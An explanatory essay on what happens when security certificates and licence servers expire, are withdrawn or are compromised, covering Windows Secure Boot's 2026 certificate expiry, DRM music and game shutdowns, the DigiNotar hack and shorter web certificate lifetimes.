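Secure Boot is a check that a PC's *firmware*, the software built into its main board, runs before the operating system starts. It controls which programs may run at that stage. This guards against *bootkits*, malicious programs that load before the operating system and can survive a fresh installation of Windows.

That decision rests on a hierarchy of keys, described in Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025). The Platform Key, at the top, usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer. The Key Enrollment Keys (KEKs) come next, and one of them is normally Microsoft's. Anyone who holds a KEK can change two lists in the firmware, an allowed list called DB and a forbidden list called DBX. Garrett's *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you* explains that the firmware runs a program whose chain of signatures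 leads to a certificate in DB, unless there is a specific reason to reject the program, such as an entry in DBX.

Since Secure Boot arrived with Windows 8, Windows PCs have carried the same Microsoft certificates from 2011. These expired in 2026:

| Certificate from 2011 | Expired | What Microsoft signed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
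| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Start-up programs from other makers, including those that load Linux |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The program that starts Windows |

Secure Boot firmware generally doesn't check certificate expiry dates. According to Zaidi's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*, it has no reliable way to confirm the time at start-up. The only clock available runs on a small battery, and anyone at the machine can reset it, so the firmware could not enforce an expiry date safely. The date matters mainly because of how Microsoft uses its keys afterwards. For the certificate that covers Linux, Zaidi describes the June date as the point when Microsoft stops signing new programs with the old key.

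A PC that never received the 2023 replacement certificates still starts, runs programs and installs ordinary Windows updates. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), the PC can no longer receive changes to either list, new protections for the program that starts Windows, or fixes for newly discovered weaknesses in the start-up process. Reports published after the last expiry date agree. On 24 October, Maldonado wrote in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) that PCs without the new certificates still started but no longer got start-up patches. WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows 10* (2026) gave much the same account a week later.

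Microsoft had not finished distributing the replacements when the first certificate expired. That day, Clubic's *Votre PC Windows 11 pourrait enfin recevoir les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported that Microsoft was extending them to more PCs. Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026) reported that in July Microsoft blocked the update on some models where installation had failed, and that some older machines without support from their makers may never get it. The Debian Linux project complains that Microsoft started late. A common rule is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which for one lasting from 2011 to 2026 means around 2018 or 2019. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' start-up programs with them in October 2025.

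Although the firmware ignores certificate expiry dates, it still rejects any program whose signer it doesn't recognise, so the change to new certificates can stop a PC from starting. Debian says that some new machines carry only the 2023 certificates and reject older software, which has already caused trouble for some users. Its developers responded with a version of their start-up program signed with both the old and new Microsoft keys.

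A reset can cause the opposite mismatch. Windows Update adds the 2023 certificate to the allowed list and installs a start-up program signed with the new key. If the manufacturer hasn't also updated the firmware, the factory settings still contain only the 2011 certificates. Replacing the main board or clearing the firmware's memory can restore those settings, and the firmware then blocks the start-up program because the 2023 certificate is no longer on the list. A PC that never received the new certificate would still start after such a reset. Microsoft supplies a recovery program that puts the certificate back, but the owner has to know it exists and may also need the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Eclypsium, a security firm that sells tools for inspecting firmware, described this risk before the deadline but didn't report how many PCs had failed this way, so the scale is unclear.

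### How protection decays

A PC with expired certificates becomes less secure when somebody finds a flaw in a start-up program that its firmware already accepts, not when the certificates expire.

Releasing a corrected start-up program doesn't remove the danger, because the old one still has a genuine signature. A bootkit called BlackLotus replaced the current Windows start-up program with an older, vulnerable one that Microsoft had also signed, exploited the flaw, and then switched off disk encryption and other defences. Microsoft repaired the flaw in May 2023, but a PC remains open to the attack until its forbidden list covers the old versions. Eclypsium's main concern is that a PC without the new KEK keeps whatever list it had when the old KEK expired. Flaws discovered later then stay usable on that PC unless the manufacturer provides new firmware or someone repairs the machine by hand.

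In July 2026, the security company ESET reported 11 vulnerable *shims*, small programs that let Linux and other software start under Secure Boot. Some dated back to 2013. Firmware still accepted them, so an attacker needed only a copy of one and a basic understanding of how it worked. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) notes that the shims were not blocked when the certificate behind them expired. Microsoft had to revoke them, and PCs that installed its updates are now protected.

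Failing open accounts for only part of that exposure. Microsoft's certificate was valid until June 2026, so firmware that strictly enforced the expiry date would still have accepted a shim from 2013 for about 13 years. The main failure was that Microsoft did not revoke the shims sooner. Strict enforcement would have helped only in the weeks between the expiry and the revocation, except on PCs that can't receive revocations, where it would have helped indefinitely.

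Owners get little sign that this is happening. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) warned on the day of the last expiry that some PCs could become less protected without notice. Eclypsium, which has a product to sell to affected companies, says that ordinary vulnerability scanners don't read the firmware's lists and that most companies couldn't say which of their machines still depend on the old KEK. By contrast, Firefox users noticed an expired certificate within hours, and Mozilla had repaired most of their browsers within a day.

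### Exchanging the defaults

If Secure Boot had failed closed, every PC without the new certificates would have failed to start Windows on 19 October, including the models on which Microsoft had blocked the update because it didn't work. Firefox could still go online and download the repair after losing its add-ons, but the owner of a PC that wouldn't start would have needed a second computer and some skill to fix it. A flat battery could also have set a PC's clock back to before the new certificates became valid, which would have stopped even a fully updated machine. An attacker at the keyboard could have set the clock back to make an expired certificate valid again, so failing closed would have stopped only some attackers.

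If Firefox had ignored the expiry date, add-ons would have kept working on 4 May 2019. Mozilla would have lost some protection, because a thief with a stolen intermediate key could have kept signing malicious add-ons after the certificate expired. But guarding against that doesn't require Firefox to disable an ad blocker it accepted the day before, since the certificate's expiry revealed nothing new about any add-on. Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it might be enough for the certificate to have been valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. That rule would need a trustworthy record of the signing time, since a thief could otherwise backdate a signature. Saint-Andre and Miller also found that Firefox's teams had no agreed view of why they signed add-ons, which made it hard to say what an expired signature should prevent.

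Firefox could have refused to install new add-ons under an expired certificate while leaving existing ones alone. Mozilla would have heard about the mistake quickly from people trying to install add-ons, and most users would have lost nothing. But a malicious add-on already installed using a stolen key would stay until Mozilla blocked it by name.

The argument for failing closed is even weaker for Ericsson's switches. The expired certificate protected a connection inside the switch, and being unable to see some readings for a few hours was much less dangerous than cutting off 30 million lines. SoftBank reached a similar conclusion and began working with its supplier on a design that restarts a switch only for faults that threaten service, and otherwise keeps it running and raises a warning.

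A warning helps only if somebody has the job of reading it. A phone network has staff on duty around the clock, so a message some weeks before the certificate expired would probably have been enough to prevent SoftBank's outage. The owner of a home PC is unlikely to act on a notice about firmware certificates, and may not be able to if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the machine. Neither stopping at expiry nor continuing to run therefore suits both kinds of system. Continuing with a warning would have served SoftBank well, but it would leave many home PCs slowly losing protection. There will also be many more expiry dates to watch as certificate issuers on the web move to shorter lifetimes.

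Whichever default a designer picks, a lapsed holder needs a way to receive its renewal. Mozilla could repair Firefox because Normandy still worked and could deliver an add-on signed with the new certificate. Windows Update is due to change certificates in 2027, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that unprepared PCs could stop getting security fixes. WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) gives the deadlines as 17 May or 19 June. Failing closed makes sense here, since a PC that accepted updates from an unverified source would be easy to attack. But the preparation also comes as an update, so a supported PC that is switched off for the months before its deadline may be unable to download the update it needs.

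## Music and games whose licence servers were switched off

Mozilla, Ericsson and Microsoft were able to replace their expired certificates, but some issuers stop granting permission on purpose. In 2008, Microsoft and Yahoo announced that they would close the licence servers behind their music shops. Microsoft withdrew its e-books in 2019, and the publisher Ubisoft closed the servers of its racing game *The Crew* in 2024. None of these companies was bankrupt, and their customers had broken no rules. How soon customers lost their purchases depended mainly on how often those purchases needed permission.

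### How often the holder needs permission

A program that contacts its issuer only once, when the owner activates it, can keep working indefinitely after the issuer is gone. A song that needs new permission for each computer keeps playing on a computer that already has permission, but can't be moved to another once the servers close. A game that needs permission constantly stops working when the servers close, or soon afterwards if it has a grace period.

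The table assumes that owners replace their computers every four years, that replacements are spread evenly over those four years, and that owners can copy a once-activated program to a new machine.

| When the holder needs permission | Copies lost at once | Lost after one year | Lost after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at activation | None | None | None |
| Whenever the computer changes | None | A quarter | All |
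| Continuously | All | All | All |

A copy that nobody has activated yet is useless from the first day in every case.

When permission lasts as long as a computer does, nobody can know in advance when it will expire. Customers discover the loss on different days, perhaps while recovering from a broken hard disk. By then the shutdown announcement may be years old, and few other customers are complaining at the same time.

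### MSN Music and Yahoo Music, 2008

Microsoft's MSN Music shop sold songs with digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what buyers can do with their copies. Before a computer could play a song, it had to fetch a licence key for that song from Microsoft's server. A customer could license at most five computers at a time. The blog Blown to Bits (2008) explained that a sixth computer had to contact the server, which would cancel one of the five licences and license the new computer. A new operating system counted as a new computer, so a customer who upgraded from Windows XP to Windows Vista needed new keys for every song.

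Microsoft stopped selling these songs in November 2006, when it opened its Zune shop. On 22 April 2008 it told customers that the server would stop issuing keys on 31 August. Streaming Media's *When DRM Key Servers Vanish, Where Do Users Turn?* quotes the email, which said that existing MSN Music keys "do not expire". A computer that already had a song's key could keep playing the song, but a replacement computer could not get a key after that date. AppleInsider's *Yahoo! Music's death at age 3 warns of DRM's risk* used the term "time bomb" for the same arrangement at Yahoo.

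Rob Bennett, the Microsoft manager who sent the email, said that running the servers and updating the code for each new operating system had become unmanageable. He suggested that customers burn their songs to CDs, which removes the protection, and copy them back onto a computer. This worked because a computer that had the keys could burn the songs without contacting the server, but customers had to do it while they still had a working computer with the keys on it.

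The digital-rights group EFF (2008) replied with an open letter to Microsoft's chief executive. It pointed out that the customers who had bought the most music would have the most work to do, and that some copyright owners might not accept such copies as legal. It also complained that the process degraded the sound. EFF demanded a public apology and either refunds or replacement songs without DRM.

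Microsoft reversed its decision on 18 June. According to Streaming Media's *Microsoft Lets the Music Play*, it promised to keep issuing keys until at least the end of 2011 and then to look at how many people still used them. That gave customers 40 more months, long enough for most people to replace a computer once. But they still depended on Microsoft for keys, so a customer who moved the songs to a new computer in 2011 would have faced the same problem when that one wore out.

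About a month later, Yahoo announced that from 1 October 2008 it would provide no more keys for songs bought from its shop and authorise no more computers. The Los Angeles Times article *Yahoo pulls an MSN Music (only faster)* (2008) called this an unusually quick exit for a company that wasn't going out of business. The EFF reported that Yahoo, like Microsoft, told customers to burn their songs to CD.

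A week after the first notice, Yahoo offered compensation. Customers could ask for coupons to replace their songs at Rhapsody, the service that was taking over Yahoo's music subscriptions. The replacements were MP3 files without copy protection, so they needed no licence server. Refunds were available to anyone with "serious problems with this arrangement", according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Offers Coupons Due To Shuttered Music Site* (2008). A Yahoo spokeswoman said the company had always intended to give refunds, but customers had to apply for them. Digital Trends' *Yahoo To Reimburse Music Buyers* gave the deadline as 31 December, which was too early to help someone whose computer broke the following spring.

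Yahoo treated its subscribers differently from customers who had bought songs. Subscribers paid for continuing access to a large catalogue, and would have lost everything at once if no other company had replaced Yahoo. All About Jazz's *Yahoo to offer refunds for ex Yahoo Music customers* reported that Yahoo was moving them all to Rhapsody, which would re-create their libraries. Rhapsody gained a regular income from subscribers, but taking on people who had already bought their songs would only have meant paying to run a key server.

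*Plenty of Blame to Go Around in Yahoo Music Shutdown* (2008), a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, partly blames the United States Congress for making it illegal to distribute certain software that gets around copy protection. The post argues that without this ban, the market could have solved customers' problem on its own.

### Microsoft's e-books, 2019

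Microsoft closed the book section of its online shop in April 2019. In July it removed the books customers had already bought. It refunded the full price and added a $25 credit for customers who had written notes in their books.

These readers lost their purchases much sooner than MSN Music customers would have, but they got all their money back without having to prove that anything had broken. The credit was for their notes, which they would lose even if they bought the same book elsewhere. Microsoft could easily afford to pay, unlike most companies that close a shop because it is losing money.

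### The Crew and the European initiative

*The Crew* needed a connection to Ubisoft's servers even for solo play. When Ubisoft closed them in spring 2024, the single-player part stopped working along with the online races (Ben, 2026, *Stop Killing Games erreicht Brüssel*). TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026) puts the number of copies at about 12 million.

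Some games, especially single-player ones, connect to a server only so the publisher can check that the copy is genuine. If the publisher removed that check, the rest of the game would still run. In other games, the server does part of the work, such as matching players with opponents or saving their progress, so permission to run the program on the player's machine isn't enough. *The Crew* was built around online play, so keeping even its single-player part playable would probably have taken more than removing a check.

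The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft in March 2026, alleging that the company had misled buyers about how long a game would remain available. Ubisoft says players bought limited access, not full ownership, according to Aaj TV's *EU rules out mandate to keep video games playable, seeks voluntary code* (2026).

The shutdown also prompted Ross Scott, a YouTuber, to start the Stop Killing Games campaign. Its supporters used the European citizens' initiative, a procedure by which a million EU citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. They collected over 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required number in 24 member states, according to the European Commission (2026). They wanted publishers to be required to leave games playable. They did not ask for ownership of the games or for publishers to keep funding them after closing them, and they said the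 requirement should cover only games not yet developed.

On 16 June 2026 the Commission refused. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) calls such a duty disproportionate, for these reasons:

- Copyright holders may decide how long a licence lasts. A game may also contain music, brands or software that the publisher has itself licensed for a limited time.
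- Handing over server software could reveal trade secrets.
- Publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and renewed licences, in an industry where 26% of European developers had lost their jobs within a year.
- Players could face security and safety risks on servers that the publisher no longer supervised, and the publisher's reputation could suffer.
- Consumer law already requires sellers to give information about the length of a contract, and can entitle buyers to refunds.

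Several of these objections are much stronger for games that run partly on a server than for games that only check a licence. Removing a licence check doesn't reveal server software or leave a badly run server behind. The European consumer organisation BEUC told the Commission that games with only a licence check could easily remain playable. A duty limited to these games would have been much cheaper, though it would still have overridden the copyright holder's right to end a licence. The Commission didn't assess that option separately. The publisher of a future game could negotiate longer licences for borrowed music and brands, but would presumably have to pay more for them.

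The existing right to a refund is also uncertain. If a customer pays in advance for five years and the publisher stops after four, the customer can claim the price of the fifth year. But many games are sold without a stated term, and the refund then depends on how long the buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. For a €70 game that closed after two years, a simple proportional refund would be €42 if the court thought five years reasonable, and nothing if it thought two years reasonable. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on these provisions, which have applied since 2022. A publisher can also reduce the refunds it might owe by clearly stating a short term before the sale.

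The campaign's organisers said the refusal surprised nobody and that "the fight goes on" (PC Gamer, *Stop Killing Games says the fight goes on*). They said the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*). They turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law then in preparation, which they hoped to amend (Techdirt, 2026, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*). The Commission presented its proposal for that law on 11 November. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), its main measures for games concern paid random prizes, virtual currencies and purchases that help a player win. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so the proposal can still be amended.

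Instead of a law, the Commission offered to explore a voluntary code of conduct for closing games. It set a deadline of the end of 2026 for starting talks. The developers' federation EGDF welcomed the idea and wants a code that suits small companies and helps museums and archives take over old games. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects that even a voluntary code could become a standard by which regulators and courts judge publishers. For now, a publisher that closes a game in Europe only has to follow the general rules on information, fair terms and refunds.

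American campaigners have had no more success. A Californian bill would have required publishers to give 60 days' notice of a shutdown and then choose between providing an offline mode, supporting servers run by players, and giving a full refund. It passed the state Assembly but failed in a Senate committee on 29 June 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records four votes in favour, three against and four abstentions, so the bill lacked a majority of the committee. In October, Representative Ritchie Torres announced a federal bill that would require publishers to offer an offline mode before closing a game's servers. He cited the basketball game NBA 2K25, which sold for $70 and will lose its servers on 31 December 2026, about two years after its release.

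### Unlocking, escrow, successors and refunds

The publisher can release a final update that removes the game's licence check. This costs the publisher little if the server only checked licences, but a lot if it also ran part of the game. The Commission says few publishers take any such step, and that players more often revive a game themselves by working out how its server behaved and building a replacement.

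A bankrupt publisher is even less likely to write a patch that unlocks its game. Its programmers may have left, and whoever winds up the company has to raise money for its creditors. Unlocking the game raises no money and may put off a buyer for the rights.

The programmers could write the unlocking function before the game goes on sale and have it run only when the game receives a signed message. Using it later would then take almost no work. The signed message is needed because a missing answer from the server could mean either that the server has been shut down or that the customer is offline. If the game unlocked itself after, say, 90 days without an answer, a customer could buy it, get a refund and keep an unlocked copy by staying offline for three months.

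In an escrow arrangement, the issuer deposits that message with an independent agent, who releases it if the issuer closes the servers or goes bankrupt. Businesses that depend on a small software company sometimes arrange this for the program's source code, and usually pay for it either directly or in the price of the software. A person buying one game lacks the bargaining power to arrange this, so a law or a large online shop would have to require it for everyone.

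Escrow is the arrangement most likely to survive a bankruptcy, because the agent already has what customers need. American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using licensed software, and rely on a related escrow agreement, even if the bankrupt firm's trustee abandons the contract. Congress wrote that rule with business customers in mind. Escrow also has practical weaknesses. The agent must be paid every year until the shutdown and may stop work if the fees stop. The deposit must match the version customers are running. If a game relies on a server, the deposit must also include working server software, which publishers regard as a trade secret. A thief who steals an unlocking message from the agent can unlock every copy at once, although this matters less as the game gets older and sells fewer copies.

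Another company can take over the licence server, as Rhapsody did for Yahoo's subscribers. The successor has to pay to run the server, so it needs a reason to want the customers. A takeover is possible even after a bankruptcy, since a buyer may want the profitable parts of the business, but customers who have already paid in full are rarely profitable. Volunteers sometimes run a game's server without pay if the publisher permits it or doesn't object. Customers usually have no say in who the successor is, and it would have the same power over them as the old owner. It could raise the price, collect more data or close the service again after a year.

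With a refund, the departing issuer pays and the holder loses the product. BEUC told the Commission that players mostly want to keep their games rather than get refunds. Refunds can still prevent some shutdowns, because a publisher that has to return part of the price may find it cheaper to keep the server running or release a patch. This pressure works only on a company with money. In a bankruptcy, customers usually have to claim alongside other unsecured creditors, who often recover little, and few people would go to the trouble over one game. Setting money aside at the time of sale would solve this, but it would raise prices or reduce margins on every copy.

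A patch written in advance and held in escrow is therefore the best remedy for a game, at least where the server only checks licences. Yahoo's replacement MP3s did much the same for music, but only because Yahoo was able and willing to pay for them.

Whether products should be unlocked when the licence issuer shuts down depends on what the licence is for. When a publisher has stopped selling a game, unlocked copies cost it little and endanger nobody. If a licence exists to prevent dangerous use, unlocking removes the control when no issuer is left to restore it. It also gives anyone who wants to escape the control a reason to bankrupt the issuer or destroy its keys. Loss of the signing keys is a known danger for safety controls such as an AI chip's licence. For these, escrow could hold a spare key for a successor issuer rather than a message that unlocks every chip. Refunds could compensate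 the owners of chips that stopped working.

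## DigiNotar: when the certificate issuer is hacked

A spare key in escrow helps customers if an issuer disappears, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. In July 2011 an intruder gained the use of signing keys at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate issuer, and made at least 531 false certificates. Somebody then used one to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers responded by rejecting every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including those that Dutch notaries, bailiffs and government departments relied on.

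### What the issuer permits

A certificate issuer, usually called a certificate authority, vouches for a website's identity for a limited time. The website holds this permission, and the visitor's browser enforces it by checking the certificate's signature and dates. A site without a valid certificate can still run, but browsers warn people away from it.

An attacker who controls part of a network can send Google's visitors to a copy of Google's site. Their browsers will show a warning unless the attacker has a false certificate for Google's name from an issuer the browsers trust. In 2011, almost any trusted issuer could issue a certificate for any site. DigiNotar earned less than €100,000 from website certificates in the first half of that year, according to *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a press release from its American owner, VASCO. Even so, most browsers would accept a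 Google certificate signed by DigiNotar.

### From break-in to disclosure

The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, first for DigiNotar and then also for the interior ministry. The dates below come from its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters the outer part of DigiNotar's network. |
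| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part that contains the signing servers. |
| 10 July | The intruder makes the first false certificates, including one for Google's sites. |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a broken daily check, which reveals certificates that match no office records. Staff begin revoking them. |
| 20 July | The intruder makes the last known false certificates. |
| 28 July | DigiNotar discovers that someone in Iran has checked the status of a false certificate. |
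| 4 August | Mass interception of Google traffic begins in Iran. |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum. |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate, and browser makers publish warnings. |

The Gmail user saw a warning only because Google had built an extra check into Chrome for certificates in its own name. Browsers without that check queried DigiNotar's status server about the certificate, and the server returned "good" 654,313 times. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count only roughly indicates the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never queried the server. The attackers could probably read victims' email and then use it to reset the victims' passwords on other services.

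DigiNotar knew about the intrusion for 41 days before the public did. Its staff thought they had contained it and did not tell the browser makers. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives this silence as one reason for no longer trusting the company. Some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's add-ons site. On 30 August VASCO still described DigiNotar's government business as "completely unaffected". Three days later, Fox-IT's early findings showed that the intruder had breached the server that signed government certificates.

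### Why nobody could list every forgery

An issuer that knows which certificates are false can revoke those and leave the rest alone. Comodo, another certificate issuer, did this in March 2011 after an attacker obtained nine false ones. *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (Seltzer, 2011) quotes an email from Rob Stradling of Comodo, who wrote that the company revoked all nine within hours and had good enough logs to be confident there were no others. Mozilla blocked the nine certificates and continued to trust Comodo.

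DigiNotar stored the logs of its signing software on the signing servers, and the intruder controlled all eight. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found deleted and altered records, so the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out misuse. Several servers also held serial numbers that matched no known certificate. One belonged to the Google certificate used in Iran, which explains why DigiNotar's revocations in July missed it.

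The investigators recognised the 531 forged certificates by their conspicuous names, such as Google, Skype and the CIA. They could have missed a forgery in the name of an ordinary Dutch company. The signing software may also have been able to produce a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate. Revoking that forgery by its serial number would have revoked the genuine certificate too.

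### Rejecting the whole issuer

Certificates forged with DigiNotar's real keys passed the signature check, and browser makers had no complete list of the forgeries. The only sure way to withdraw the impostors' permission was to reject every certificate signed with those keys, including those held by honest websites.

A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and suggested that another competent authority run DigiNotar for a while. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that new management could not recall the false certificates already in use. A company that takes over a bankrupt issuer can keep using its keys, but one that takes over a hacked issuer needs new keys, and all the issuer's customers need new certificates.

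DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to the trade magazine CIO. The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, warned that withdrawing them at once would disrupt or block automatic communication between computers. A person who sees a browser warning can telephone the office instead, but a program usually fails. At the vehicle registry, every connected organisation, including the police and insurers, had to change certificates at the same moment or data exchange would collapse. A later audit, *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that the government knew too little about how many of its certificates were in use and what kinds they were.

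The government first asked browser makers to keep trusting its own certificates, which had a separate chain to a state root. Mozilla agreed, but reversed the exemption within days when the government withdrew its assurance that the certificates were safe. In the early hours of 3 September, Donner announced on television that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar. That night the government also took over the company's operations. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, by letter that this would allow a controlled move to other issuers.

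The takeover could not make the old certificates trustworthy, but it kept them working while their owners replaced them. This also required Microsoft's help, because an update due on 6 September would make Windows reject everything from DigiNotar. Microsoft delayed the automatic update in the Netherlands for a week at the government's request, although Dutch users could still install it manually (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*).

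Windows failed open in the Netherlands that week. The risk was reduced because, on newer versions of Windows, Microsoft had already stopped trusting the two roots behind every forgery that it knew of. Fox-IT had also found no evidence that anyone had misused the government certificates, but this was weak reassurance because the intruder had tampered with the logs. Windows XP users were still waiting for a fix for even the known forgeries. The delay gave the government time to test its critical systems and move them to other certificates. When the update arrived on 13 September, it caused limited disruption, with problems at a few municipalities, according to a further letter to the Tweede Kamer (2011).

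DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. VASCO had expected a minimal impact three weeks earlier but now expected significant losses (VASCO, 2011). On 28 September the remaining government certificates became invalid, along with those that notaries and bailiffs used for legally binding signatures. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2011) that it still had to arrange for notaries and bailiffs to keep exchanging data with the land registry for a while. Replacing all the certificates took months, according to the Dutch magazine Computable.

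Nico van Eijk, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argued in Computers & Law (2013) that the takeover and the negotiations with Microsoft had no legal basis. He wanted the law to cover such steps, both so that the government could act properly in a crisis and to prevent abuse. A state that can take over an issuer overnight to protect its customers could also do so for other purposes.

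### Second issuers, separate keys and public logs

The Dutch government had seven approved issuers, so it could buy replacements from the other six. One of them, KPN/Getronics, had to expand production very quickly, and an auditor had to check each certificate before release, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. That autumn KPN/Getronics stopped issuing certificates as a precaution while investigators looked into a possible breach. Donner later reported that the investigators had found its government certificate system uncompromised, and the company resumed issuing. A second issuer therefore needs spare capacity, and customers are safer with a third. But unless each certificate needs several issuers' signatures, every additional issuer is another target for attackers.

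Using separate keys for separate groups of customers can limit how many have to replace their certificates after a hack. DigiNotar had separate keys for websites, government departments and other groups, which is why Mozilla could briefly exempt the government. But the signing servers shared one set of administrator accounts, so the intruder could reach them all. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could rule out misuse only for the shop payments key, because staff needed a smartcard to activate it and that card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

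After the DigiNotar hack, engineers at Google developed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that addresses the missing list of forged certificates. Before a certificate goes into use, the issuer normally sends the certificate's contents to logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. Chrome has required these timestamps for new certificates since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now require them too. Each operator also regularly signs a short fingerprint calculated from all the entries in its log. Deleting or changing an old entry would change the fingerprint, so outsiders who keep earlier fingerprints can detect tampering.

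If such logs had been in use in 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar would have had to publish the Google certificate to make it work. Google could have found it around 10 July, seven weeks before the Gmail user's warning. DigiNotar could also have compared the public entries with its customers' orders, even though its own records were unreliable.

The logs only help if somebody reads them. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that Fina, a Croatian issuer, had made 12 certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The first dated from February 2024. All 12 were in the logs, but Cloudflare had failed to notice them.

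Timestamps from independent logs also let browsers reject an issuer gradually. In 2011 Firefox blocked DigiNotar certificates dated after 1 July more strictly than older ones, but Veditz acknowledged that an intruder with enough access could forge the date. To backdate a log's timestamp, an intruder would also need that log's key. When Google stopped trusting Entrust, a large issuer with a record of breaking industry rules, Chrome continued to accept certificates logged before a cut-off in November 2024, so Entrust's customers could keep those until they expired. But this would not be safe after an undetected theft, because forgeries logged before the cut-off would also remain valid.

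### Why revoking single certificates works poorly

Attackers can often block revocation checks, but in Iran they didn't need to. DigiNotar's server answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of revoking, so even a browser that rejected certificates it couldn't check would have accepted the forged certificate. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates in its office records, which effectively revoked the forgeries nobody had identified.

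Checking whether certificates have been revoked can also slow ordinary browsing. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers set common standards, describes web pages that load material from many sites and need dozens of checks, each of which can delay the page. Chrome and Firefox can avoid some of these delays by downloading lists of revoked certificates in advance, but a forgery that nobody has discovered won't be on any list.

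Issuers are also reluctant to revoke certificates that busy websites are using. The industry's rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases and five days in others. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had affected about three million certificates. By the deadline it had revoked 1.7 million, most of which their owners had already replaced. It left more than a million valid because revoking them would have broken too many sites. Certificates with an expiry date stop being valid even if the issuer is unwilling to revoke them.

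### The move to 47 days

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum adopted Apple's proposed schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes. Twenty-five issuers and all four participating browser makers voted in favour, five issuers abstained, and none voted against. Issuers had limited ability to refuse. Ristić (2025) recalls that when they rejected a shorter limit in 2020, Apple imposed a 398-day limit anyway. An issuer is useful to websites only while browsers accept its certificates, so it too needs the browser makers' permission to operate.

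The dates and limits below are from DigiCert, a large issuer. The last two columns are calculated with the earlier formula, assuming that sites renew certificates two-thirds of the way through their life, or after four days for six-day certificates.

| Certificate issued | Maximum validity (days) | Renewed after (days) | Harmless outage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 | 265 | 133 |
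| From 15 March 2026 | 200 | 133 | 67 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 | 31 | 16 |
| Six-day certificate (optional) | 6.7 | 4 | 2.7 |

Let's Encrypt plans to cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 45 days by February 2028. It does not plan to make its six-day certificates the default, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*.

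The same ballot will eventually cut how long an issuer can reuse an old check that the applicant controls a site's name, from 398 days to 10. The shorter limit protects the buyer of a name from a previous owner who still has a certificate for it.

Only very short certificate lifetimes would have helped in the DigiNotar case. The false Google certificate was valid for two years. A 47-day certificate issued on 20 July, the date of the last known forgery, would have lasted until 5 September, a week after the attack became public. A six-day certificate issued that day would have expired by 27 July, before the mass interception began.

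An intruder could get around short certificate lifetimes by signing many certificates in advance, each valid for a different week. Public logs make this harder, because browsers require each certificate to have log timestamps, and anyone watching the logs could then see it. Short lifetimes also don't stop a thief who still has the key, who can sign a new certificate each week until browsers stop trusting that key.

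### Whether shorter lifetimes make outages worse

Ordinary breakdowns give little support to Borg's objection, quoted earlier, that six-day certificates turn Let's Encrypt into a frightening single point of failure. When Let's Encrypt found its bug in 2020, it stopped issuing certificates for a little over two hours. Sites that renew their six-day certificates after four days could get through an outage more than 30 times as long.

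A suspected break-in is more dangerous, because a responsible issuer stops signing until it knows what happened. Fox-IT started work at DigiNotar on 30 August, and the government published its interim report on 5 September. If an issuer of six-day certificates stopped signing for those six days, its customers' certificates would begin to expire after 2.7 days. By the end of the six days, (6 − 2.7) / 4, or about 83%, of the sites would have no valid certificate unless they had found another issuer. With 47-day certificates, none would have expired. An issuer of six-day certificates would therefore be under heavy pressure to keep signing while an intruder might still be inside.

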